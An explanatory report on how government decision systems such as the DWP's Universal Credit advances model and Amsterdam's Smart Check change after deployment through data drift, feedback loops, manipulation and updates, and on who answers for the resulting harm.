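# AI decision systems in government that change after deployment, and who answers for the harm

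## What a government decision system is, and what counts as a change in its behaviour

A government decision system is everything that turns a person's case into an official outcome: a statistical model or a language model, the data fed into it, the cut-off the authority applies to the model's output, and the staff and procedures that handle the case afterwards. Public bodies use these systems to choose benefit claims for investigation, rank premises for inspection, screen applications and draft decisions. In most of these systems, the model sorts the cases and an official decides the ones it selects.

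In May 2022, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began using a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to the National Audit Office (NAO). Other government models are older. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning in and with the public sectors of five countries. They included tax officials whose models looked for fraudulent returns, and a modeller in a justice ministry whose work helped to allocate courses in prisons.

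### From a case to an outcome

For example, a new Universal Credit claimant who cannot wait for the first monthly payment can ask for an advance. When the request comes in, the Universal Credit computer system passes the details of the claim to DWP's model. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a DWP transparency record of December 2025, describes the model as a supervised binary classifier. Its builders fit this kind of program to past requests with known outcomes, and it then gives each new request a probability of being fraudulent. This probability is the risk score. Requests that score above a threshold go to staff for review, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

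An employee then reviews the available information and approves or declines the payment. The employee sees no score and doesn't know that a model chose the request, because DWP mixes the model's referrals with a control group. Claimants can appeal in the ordinary way but have no separate way to challenge the model, so an appeal contests the employee's decision rather than the selection that led to it.

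The published figures make it hard to judge what the model achieves and whom it harms. DWP reports that it is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. If 2 per cent of random requests were fraudulent (an invented figure), 6 per cent of the requests the model flags would be, and 94 of every 100 people flagged would be honest. The department withholds the number of referrals. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official, reports that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone.

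Official statements about such systems depend heavily on what the speaker counts as part of the system. In October 2026 a minister said in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all decisions. Both statements can be true, because a review is not yet a fraud investigation. But a claimant who has to find extra documents may not notice the difference, which is a good reason to count the staff and the procedures as part of the system.

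Different bodies often control different parts of a decision system. DWP lists no third party for the advances model, and one of its own teams is responsible for it. Other authorities buy from outside suppliers. One contractor interviewed by Veale and colleagues had agreed a target accuracy of about 75 per cent with a city's police force, then built it a risk score for knife crime among gang members. A tax official worried about a large vendor selling a poorer European country models trained on other countries' data, when the buyer seemed unwilling to pay for staff who could understand or alter them. Another firm may own the underlying infrastructure. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes a public sector dependent on a few large suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS. Even where a supplier provides the model, the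 authority usually controls the threshold, the reviewers and the final decision, and the EU's AI Act attaches separate duties to the two roles.

### An office that pays hardship claims

An invented benefits office makes one-off payments to people who cannot cover their rent or food. It receives 10,000 claims a month and scores each one with a model from an outside supplier. The model uses three yes-or-no facts: whether the claimant's income is irregular, whether the claimant has moved home in the past six months, and whether the file records an error in an earlier claim. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0.

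z = −3 + 2 × (irregular income) + 2 × (recent move) + 2 × (earlier error)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A claim scores 0.05 with no yes answers, 0.27 with one, 0.73 with two and 0.95 with three. The office has set its threshold at 0.7, so a claim with any two yes answers goes to staff, who ask for documents and then pay or refuse. In the first month, 500 claims cross the threshold and the office pays the other 9,500 without further checks. The scheme is new, so no file yet records an earlier error.

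A behaviour change is a change over time in which outcomes the decision system gives to which people. It can happen even if nobody changes the model's parameters (the four numbers in the first formula), the threshold or the code. Suppose that in the sixth month the town's largest employer stops paying monthly salaries and starts paying by the shift, and that 300 of that month's claimants work there and have recently moved. Under the old payroll, each would have scored 0.27 and received the money at once. Now each scores 0.73. Staff have 800 files to review instead of 500, and 300 people wait for a payment that they would have received immediately in the spring, with the same need and the same entitlement.

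This is possible because the model is only one step in a longer process. A person's circumstances are recorded, the model scores the record, the score and the threshold determine whether staff see the claim, and staff decide the outcome. Fixing the model's parameters fixes only the step from record to score. The new payroll changed how circumstances were recorded. Overworked reviewers could change how staff decide, for instance by refusing files with a missing payslip when they used to ask for it. A change in who applies also counts as a change in the system's behaviour, because different people are then flagged, even if the office would have treated each applicant the same way a year earlier.

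A behaviour change can also be an improvement. One tax agency in the interviews by Veale and colleagues had often wrongly allowed certain deductions in previous years. A new model flagged these deductions for refusal, in line with the law. So many people called to complain that the agency built a tool to help its call-centre staff explain individual results.

### Four sources of change

The payroll case is an example of data drift, which is a change in the live cases, or in how their features relate to the truth, compared with the data used to build the model. Legislation can cause it too. The modeller in the justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that changes in sentencing bring different sorts of people into prison, and so into the model's population. In a police department, a tip-off led officers to start looking for human trafficking at car washes, and the department's model then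 predicted trafficking only at car washes. The modeller called this a loop, though strictly it would become one only once officers followed the predictions back to the car washes.

In a feedback loop, the system's own decisions alter the data or behaviour on which its later decisions depend. The hardship office's reviewers open 500 files a month and record the small mistakes they find in many of them, such as a misdated payslip. A year later, a shift worker who has long since settled at her address claims again. She would otherwise score 0.27, but an earlier error recorded in her file raises her score to 0.73, although here too every parameter has stayed fixed. Her neighbour, also on shifts, made the same mistake in a claim that nobody opened, and the office pays him the same day.

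Adversarial manipulation means deliberately creating inputs or training data to produce an outcome that the true facts would not justify. For example, a fraud ring works out that the office never checks people with steady incomes and settled addresses, so it files 200 claims with forged payslips that fit that profile. Each claim scores 0.05. Intent separates manipulation from drift, and the data alone may not reveal it. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a mother who rang whenever her child was out after ten at night, then rang back half an hour later to say all was well. Her calls led a model of missing-person reports to predict that children always vanish at ten, a pattern that a saboteur could also have produced. The modeller had to remove her calls by hand.

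The supplier or the authority can also change the system on purpose, which is an update. In response to a critical audit, the hardship office lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.25. Everyone with a single yes now goes to review, and if there are 2,500 such claimants a month, the number of files to review rises from 500 a month to 3,000. The supplier has not changed the model, but the decision system has changed more than it did when the employer changed its payroll.

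One source of change often sets off another. According to DWP's record, the department retrains the advances model if performance falls significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities, so drift can lead to an update. The head of a predictive policing project told Veale and colleagues that patrols displaced crime, and that in the first four weeks of the trial "the probability of being correct just tanked". He could not tell whether criminals were responding to the patrols or the police had dealt with the easiest cases. His team began re-evaluating the model every two to three weeks, so a suspected feedback loop led to regular updates.

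### Faults that were there from the start

A system can also do harm without changing. Suppose the supplier's software had treated anyone with two employers as having an irregular income. Nurses with a second job would have gone to review from the first month, and a competent test on that month's claims would have exposed the fault. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, did harm through a fixed rule of this kind. A system whose behaviour has changed would have passed such a test when the authority approved it, but would fail the same test now.

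The distinction is less clear than it sounds. Some of the original 500 flagged claimants were probably honest shift workers who had just moved, and the model was as wrong about them in the first month as it was about the 300 in the sixth. The payroll change made a rare error common. A supplier can fairly point out that the population changed, but a claimant can fairly answer that the model could never distinguish shift work from fraud, and that the office accepted this while few people suffered from it.

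Nobody can settle whether a system's behaviour has changed without records from the beginning. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals for review than UK nationals, although reviewers were no more likely to reject them after a referral. Some age groups were also more likely to be referred, and their referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP judged the concerns minimal, kept the model running and decided to retrain it. Without the same measurements from the model's first months, one year's figures cannot show whether the disparities were there at the start, in May 2022, or had grown since.

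### Accountability, responsibility and liability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to the loss of a minister's post or reputation, and they need only be possible. Publishing information does not by itself meet this definition, because it does not ensure that anyone will examine the conduct.

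A recent examination of the advances model, described in the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), roughly fits this pattern. The IMA, a UK watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, looked into concerns that the model put certain nationalities at a disadvantage. DWP officials met its staff, received them on site and shared classified information. The IMA accepted that nationality was not a risk factor in the model and took no further action. DWP gave an account and the IMA, as the forum, judged it, though the public cannot read most of what passed between them. The IMA's finding is compatible with the uneven referrals in DWP's own assessment, because a model can treat groups differently through other features that correlate with nationality.

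In this sense of accountability, the actor answers after the fact. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts establishing facts and assigning causality among the tasks of accountability. When a system changes over time, the forum has to find out which model, threshold and data produced the disputed decision, and an explanation of the current version may not help.

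A person is morally responsible for a harm if they deserve blame for it, which usually depends on what they knew or should have known and what they could have done about it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or otherwise put it right. Accountability, moral responsibility and liability often occur without one another. The director of the hardship office may have to explain a wrong refusal to a parliamentary committee even if she could not have foreseen it. The office may owe the claimant money even if no employee deserves blame. A reviewer who refuses a claim without opening the file deserves blame even if the claimant never appeals and nobody asks for an explanation.

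Suppose a reviewer working through the 800 files refuses payment to one of the 300 shift workers, who was entitled to it. The supplier delivered a model that passed its tests. The director approved it on good evidence, the reviewer followed the procedure, and the employer changed only its payroll. Does the change since approval move responsibility for the wrong decision from one of them to another, divide it among them, or remove it?

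## Data drift: the population changes while the model stays the same

The wrong refusal at the hardship office began with a payroll change that neither the office nor the supplier controlled. Whether either should have noticed depends on the kind of change, because some changes are visible in the incoming claims and others can be found only by checking whether the decisions were right.

Statisticians describe these changes with two variables. X stands for the features the model uses, which at the hardship office are irregular income, a recent move and an earlier error. Y stands for what the model tries to predict, which is 1 if a claim is wrong (the office should not pay it as it stands) and 0 if it is correct. P(X) describes how common each combination of features is, P(Y) is the share of all claims that are wrong, and P(Y|X) is the share that are wrong among claims from people with a particular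 combination. A model estimates P(Y|X) from old cases and applies that estimate to new ones.

### Three forms of drift

Researchers call it covariate shift when P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Different people apply, but each profile is as risky as before. Suppose a new law opens the hardship scheme to students, many of whom have irregular incomes and have just moved. The office flags more claims, but a student's claim is as likely to be wrong as anyone else's with the same three answers. The scores are as good as they were, and the office mainly needs more reviewers.

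The distribution of true outcomes, P(Y), can change too, which *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, calls label drift. The office's old online form caught half of all mistakes before people submitted their claims, but the redesigned form does not. Wrong claims double, though they come from the same kinds of people as before, and all the scores are now too low.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the same features now imply a different chance of the outcome. Suppose a returned rent deposit starts to count as savings. People who have just moved are now more likely to submit a wrong claim, even though their three answers to the model are the same as last month. Staff can also cause concept drift unintentionally. If a new team records a recent move whenever someone corrects a misspelt address, a "yes" for recent move no longer means what it did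 in the old data, but the model still adds 2 for it. Veale and colleagues point out that public bodies collect data mainly to run their services, and that the people responsible for the model can easily miss changes in how staff record it.

Real changes usually mix these forms. When the town's largest employer began paying by the shift, the number of claimants with both an irregular income and a recent move rose from 500 to 800, which is a change in P(X). Suppose that 300 of the original 500 had submitted wrong claims, but only 15 of the 300 newcomers had. The share of wrong claims in this group then fell from 60 to 39 per cent, which is a change in P(Y|X), but the model still gave all 800 people a score of 0.73. The office could have seen the group growing by counting claimants, but it had to find out which claims were wrong to learn that the group had become less risky.

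### A good test result and mostly false flags

Suppose a rival supplier offers the hardship office a model that it tested on 1,000 old claims, half of them wrong. The model flagged 400 of the 500 wrong claims (80 per cent) and 50 of the 500 correct ones (10 per cent), so 89 per cent of its flags were right.

Errors are rarer among live claims. If 7 per cent of a month's 10,000 claims are wrong, the model flags 560 of the 700 wrong ones and 930 of the 9,300 correct ones, and only 38 per cent of its flags are right. In general, if p is the share of claims that are wrong:

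share of flags that are right = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

With p at 3 per cent, only one flag in five is right.

The model distinguishes wrong claims from correct ones as well as it did in the test. Its overall accuracy rises from 85 to 89 per cent because correct claims are now more common and it passes most of them. A police modeller described a similarly misleading accuracy figure to Veale and colleagues. His force's model of car accidents drew on 40 million records, hardly any of which involved a crash. The model therefore looked almost perfectly accurate, which impressed senior managers, but only about a fifth of its warnings were right.

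This gap between test data and live cases counts as data drift, but it exists on the first day of use, so it is not a change since approval. Anyone with a rough idea of how many live claims were wrong could have predicted the result before launch with simple arithmetic. That matters for responsibility, because an authority can hardly call such a result unforeseeable.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

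In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over from caseworkers the first screening of welfare applications, which selects those that deserve investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it did investigate, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers.

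Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how each feature contributes to a score. It used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

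The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city calculated the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

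To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and non-Western applicants labelled as not worth investigating, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the link in the model between suspicion and the features common among non-Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap between parents and other applicants, and the city had not tried to correct any bias other than nationality.

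The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop. It argued in March 2022 that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that the model was disproportionate. The city went ahead with a live pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, but *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

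| Whom the process was more likely to flag wrongly | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch, by 30 per cent | Men, by 14 per cent |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 per cent |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, although the project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose errors fell more heavily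 on women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still gives the city's finding from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process.

### How much of this was drift?

The extra flags probably had little to do with any change in Amsterdam's population. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. It assumes that half the training cases and 7 per cent of live applications warranted investigation, and that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training cases. A score at the threshold of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Adjusting for the rarer live cases multiplies these odds by 0.07/0.93, which gives 0.096. People scoring at the threshold would therefore have had only about a 9 per cent chance of warranting investigation. The city would have needed a threshold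 of about 0.94 to flag only people whose real chance was above 56 per cent.

The calculation treats the 7 per cent of applications that caseworkers flagged as the share that deserved investigation, but nobody knows the true share. Staff had already found the training cases suspicious, so these cases may have differed from ordinary applications in more than their error rate. Even so, the city had both figures before the pilot, and a mismatch this large called for a new threshold or a very cautious start.

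A better threshold would not necessarily have prevented the reversal of bias. The city reweighted the model between the first test and the pilot, which explains part of the swing on nationality. But reweighting had only made the rates of wrongful flagging equal for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and those rates diverged again in the pilot. Reweighting explains even less of the change on gender, because the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often before the pilot and began wrongly flagging women more often during it.

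The labels are another possible cause. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, and other figures suggest it was very loose. A city official told the reporters that more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, yet more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating. Experts reviewed applications in the 2021–22 test with nothing at stake for the applicants, whereas investigators in the pilot handled real cases. If the investigators cleared women more readily than men, more women would have counted as wrongly flagged, even with the same applicants and the same model. This would also help to explain why the pilot's errors resembled the caseworkers', since a bias in the final judgement would show up whether the model or a caseworker had flagged the application. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the published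 pattern at least as well as drift does.

Chance may also have contributed to the 22 per cent gap, for which Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women. The rate for women would be 22 per cent higher, a difference of 3.3 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 6.9 points, which includes zero. With more false flags in both groups, the same 22 per cent gap would be stronger evidence of a real difference.

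Real drift remains possible, because more than a year passed between the last application in the first test and the start of the pilot, and the applicants may well have changed. Checking this would require each applicant's features and outcome. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing these, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals by group. Comparing the totals from before and after reweighting helps isolate the effect of that step, but it cannot distinguish a change in applicants from a change in how investigators judged them. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test cases. Using an explainable model does not solve this problem, because knowing why an applicant scored 0.6 does not explain why flags that were right in one year were wrong in another.

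The accounts differ on whether there was a comparison group. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. A better experiment would have run both versions of the model on both sets of applications and had the same investigators judge a random sample without knowing which ones the model had flagged. "Drift" is a poor name for the episode as a whole, and nobody can say how much of the reversal was due to it.

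### Detecting drift from the incoming cases

The cheapest way to look for drift is to compare the features of new cases with those of old ones. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into bins and adds up one term for each bin:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the share of old cases in a bin and a is the share of new ones. Many organisations raise an alarm when the index reaches 0.2. At the hardship office, the share of claimants with both an irregular income and a recent move rose from 5 to 8 per cent. With two bins, one for these claimants and one for everybody else, the index is only 0.015. That change made 300 people wait for their money, but it would not have triggered an alarm.

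The index can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard income dataset, drawing every day's cases from the same population. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 cases it raised one on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. Small batches differ from one another by chance, which the index registers as drift. Amsterdam's pilot handled fewer than 20 applications a day, so a daily check would have been useless there, and collecting 200 cases would have taken about 11 days.

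The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did better, averaging less than one false alarm in 30 days. When Singh made people in the data older, the test detected the change on up to 90 per cent of days. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, also raised few false alarms but missed nearly all of the real drift, at least with its default settings. An official who saw only a dashboard with no alarms could not have told which method was missing drift.

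Monitoring many features at once makes false alarms more likely. Fourteen independent daily tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one on about half of all days. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, makes each test stricter. Singh concludes that it reduces false alarms but misses more drift. However, the detailed counts of false alarms are identical with and without the correction, so the experiment is weak evidence that the correction reduces them.

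Even a perfect comparison of features cannot show whether a model is making more mistakes. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital data from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and included patients outside that range in the test, performance clearly dropped. An alarm that went off whenever new patients differed from old ones would have been valuable in the second experiment but a nuisance in the first.

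Their own method looks for changes that matter. It generates many plausible variants of a model and measures how often they disagree with the model's predictions on familiar cases. If the strongest disagreement on new cases is unusually high, the method raises an alarm, without needing the true outcomes. In the hospital data, it raised few alarms over the years but did react to the shift in age. It was much less reliable with few cases. On heart disease data from different hospitals, where the model was known to do worse, it detected the problem in 38 per cent of trials with 10 patients, 25 per cent with 20 and 69 per cent with 50, and the results varied widely between runs.

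No method that uses only the features can detect every kind of drift. If the law changes and the same people submit the same answers, the distribution of the features, P(X), stays the same, although many of the model's predictions are now wrong. An official who reads the new law can detect this drift better than any statistical test.

### Why the true outcomes come late or never

An authority can track the error rate directly if it knows the true outcomes, but the hardship office learns them mostly for the claims it flags, because staff pay the rest without checks. A wrongly refused claimant may win an appeal months later or never appeal, and an overpayment may be found only in an audit, if at all. Sometimes an authority cannot observe the true outcome. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that he had to use convictions as a stand-in for reoffending, although police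 may catch some groups more often than others. If policing changes, the recorded outcome can drift while people's behaviour stays the same.

An office can fill part of the gap by checking some unflagged cases at random, much as the UK's benefits department mixes a control group into the referrals from its advances model. Detecting a change this way takes many checks. The rival supplier's model would miss 140 wrong claims a month among the 8,510 it does not flag. If staff checked 200 of those at random, they would find about three wrong claims. If the model then began to miss twice as many, they would find six or seven, a difference that could easily arise by chance in a single month. The office would have to check far more claims or wait several months, and either choice would burden claimants.

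Practitioners elsewhere face similar problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes difficulties including detecting drift and collecting reliable data on true outcomes, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. The paper draws on three workshops and a literature review organised by NIST, the US standards institute.

An authority that finds drift will often retrain the model on recent cases. But most recent cases with known outcomes are ones the old model selected for checking. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) would treat retraining as a legal event if it changes the model enough.

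## Feedback loops: decisions that shape the system's later data

The hardship office opens only the claims that its model flags, so retraining on recent cases can carry the model's past choices into its next version. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The decisions that a model guides also determine which cases have a known outcome, or label, for the next model to learn from.

Suppose the supplier retrains the model only on the 500 claims that staff opened in the first month. All of these claimants had an irregular income, a recent move and no earlier error, so the supplier cannot estimate how much a recent move adds to the risk, and countless settings of the model's four parameters fit the data equally well. The supplier could instead count every unopened claim as correct. About 2,500 claimants a month have only one of the three risk factors. If 4 per cent of their claims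 are wrong, the office pays 100 wrong claims from this group, but the training data label them all as correct. The new model would score these people close to zero, and staff would have even less reason to check their claims.

Unlike the payroll change, which came from a local employer, this distortion comes from the office's own choice of which claims to open, so the office can hardly blame anyone else for it.

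### Two districts with the same error rate

Suppose the office covers two districts, North and South, and one claim in ten is wrong in each. Staff can make 100 checks a month and start with 60 in North and 40 in South, because more of them happen to work in North. On average they find six wrong claims in North and four in South. If a manager allocates the next month's checks in proportion to these finds, North gets 60 and South gets 40 again. The results appear to justify this split every month, even though the two districts have the same error rate and North has more finds only because it gets more checks.

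A manager who sends all 100 checks wherever the count is highest does more damage. North gets every check from the second month, and its count rises by about ten a month while South's stays at four. Later results can't correct the mistake, because nobody checks claims in South any more.

Dividing the number of finds by the number of checks solves the problem, since 6 out of 60 and 4 out of 40 are both 10 per cent. To do this, the office must record every check, including those that found nothing, and keep making some checks in both districts. A model trained only on a list of past finds cannot correct for the number of checks in each district, because the list does not include it.

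### An urn model of police patrols

Chance can make such counts uneven even when an office starts fairly. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model of police patrols to work out the consequences in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the aim is to match each area's share of patrols to its share of crime. An urn holds one red ball for each recorded crime in A and one black ball for each in B. Each day the system draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area, and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the system adds another ball of that colour. The system uses only these counts. The officer finds crime at the area's true rate, which is a generous assumption, and at first only crimes the officer finds enter the records.

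When both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols, but nothing in the process moves the share of red balls towards half. The share eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts of red and black balls. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, it will probably end up between 50 and 69 per cent. With three red and two black, anything from 19 to 93 per cent is plausible, and with one of each, every share is equally likely.

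When the rates differ, the balls that enter the urn favour the area with more crime by more than they should. If n is the number of balls for an area and λ its crime rate, then:

chance that the next new ball is red = n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Suppose the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. With equal numbers of balls, the next new ball is black with a probability of 52.4 per cent, which is B's fair share of patrols. But as the share of black balls grows, the officer goes to B more often and finds more crime there. The chance that the next new ball is black then depends on patrol frequency multiplied by the crime rate, when it should depend only on the crime rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B receives every patrol, with probability 1.

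That long-run outcome can take an extremely long time to arrive. Without random variation, B's count grows as A's count to the power of 1.1. Starting from equal counts, A's count would have to grow about 3.5 billion times over before B received 90 per cent of the patrols. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, A's count would only have to grow ninefold. A system that discards old records also reaches that share sooner, because new finds make up more of its total. The proof is therefore a practical warning mainly where the areas' rates differ a good deal or the system discards old records quickly.

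Police also learn of crimes from the public, and these reports arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. According to the paper's abstract, reports can weaken the runaway effect but "cannot entirely remove it". How much remains depends on the rates and weights used. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent again, and equal weight on reported and discovered crime, the paper's formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6 per cent, only slightly above the correct 52.4. This result holds only if people in both areas report crime at its true rate, regardless of where the police go, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

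The proposed correction discards some of the finds from places the officer visits often. After each find, the system draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the colours differ. If the officer spends 90 per cent of days in A, a find there has a 10 per cent chance of being recorded, and a find in B has a 90 per cent chance. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, equal crime rates now produce equal numbers of records. At a 90–10 split, however, the method discards 82 per cent of all finds. An authority can get the same effect without this waste by weighting every find by one divided by the chance of a patrol, as survey statisticians do. Crimes reported by the public need no such correction.

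Ensign and colleagues then simulated patrols in Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 drug incidents in the area with the most, 379 in the second and 7 in one chosen at random. Estimates of drug use based on health surveys differed far less, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to those estimates would give the top area 56.7 per cent when paired with the second and 61 per cent when paired with the random one. In the urn model without public reports, the top area's share drifted towards 100 per cent in both pairings. The researchers also ran the forecasting method of PredPol, a commercial product, for a simulated year. Its allocations fluctuated wildly from run to run, but after the correction they fluctuated around the right values.

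The paper establishes that such a system need not correct itself, even if its officers are perfectly unbiased, but it is not evidence of what happened on any real patrol. It used past records from Oakland and simulated the officers and everything they found. Patrols also have no effect on crime in the model, whereas the head of a predictive policing project interviewed by Veale and colleagues thought that patrols displaced it. A force that forecasts burglary works mostly from victims' reports, so its data depend much less on where it sends officers. Benefits offices resemble the version of the model without public reports more than most police forces do, because a misdated payslip has no victim to report it, and tip-offs cover only some of the other cases.

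### When people react to the model

In the urn model, crime rates stay fixed and only the records become inaccurate. A decision system can also change what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models this by making the data depend on the model in use. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when an authority uses a model with parameters θ.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error once people had reacted to that model. In symbols:

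stable: θ_S minimises the average error of θ on D(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O minimises the average error of θ on D(θ)

Suppose the hardship office forecasts the share of shift workers' claims that are wrong, and demands more documents from them when the forecast is higher. More documents lead to more mistakes, so suppose the true share is 0.10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast. The office starts with a forecast of 10 per cent, and 15 per cent of the claims turn out to be wrong. It raises the forecast to 15 per cent, then to 17.5, and eventually settles at 20. That forecast is stable because it matches the true share, and a supplier who tested it on last month's claims would see nothing wrong with it. But half of the wrong claims exist only because of the extra paperwork. A forecast of zero would be false, since 10 per cent of claims would still be wrong, but it would be optimal because its average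 squared error would be the lowest of any forecast, at 0.10 compared with 0.16 for the stable one.

Repeated retraining is certain to settle if people react weakly enough. The condition is

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The error function must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change with the parameters or the data. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so the distance halves each round.

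If the condition doesn't hold, retraining may never settle. If every extra point on the forecast caused more than one extra point of wrong claims, the forecast would rise to its maximum. If people instead take much more care when they expect a check, the forecast can swing up and down by growing amounts. For example, if the share of wrong claims is 0.44 − 1.2θ, where θ is the forecast, a forecast of 25 per cent is followed by 14, 27 and 11 per cent.

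Few benefits offices could rely on this guarantee. It assumes that the authority sees the outcomes of all its cases, but with selective labels it sees only some of them. The hardship office also uses a threshold. A tiny change in the parameters could lift everyone with a single yes above it and send 2,500 more people to review at once, which is too large a jump for any small value of ε to describe.

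Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, sort loops by the part of the process that a decision alters. At the hardship office their categories look roughly like this:

| What the decision alters | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | People who had to wait for weeks do not apply again | People |
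| A person's circumstances | A family refused help falls behind on rent and has to move | People |
| The outcome | Demands for more documents lead to more mistakes | People |
| The recorded features | An opened claim leaves an "earlier error" on file | Records |
| The training data | Only opened claims have a known outcome | Records |

An authority can repair distorted records by weighting them or by checking some of the cases it ignored, but weighting cannot restore a home that a family has lost. The family's next claim will include a recent move, which raises its score. Because the move is real, an audit comparing the records with the facts would find them accurate, and the auditors might credit the model with predicting hardship that the office had helped to cause.

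### The visa-streaming tool

From 2015, the UK Home Office used a streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Nationality was one of the factors, as in the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits. Officials examined red applications more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court, arguing that it discriminated by nationality and that past refusals fed into later ratings. In August 2020 the Home Office stopped using the tool and promised a redesign, without accepting the allegations. The case never reached a judgment, so no court decided whether the feedback loop existed.

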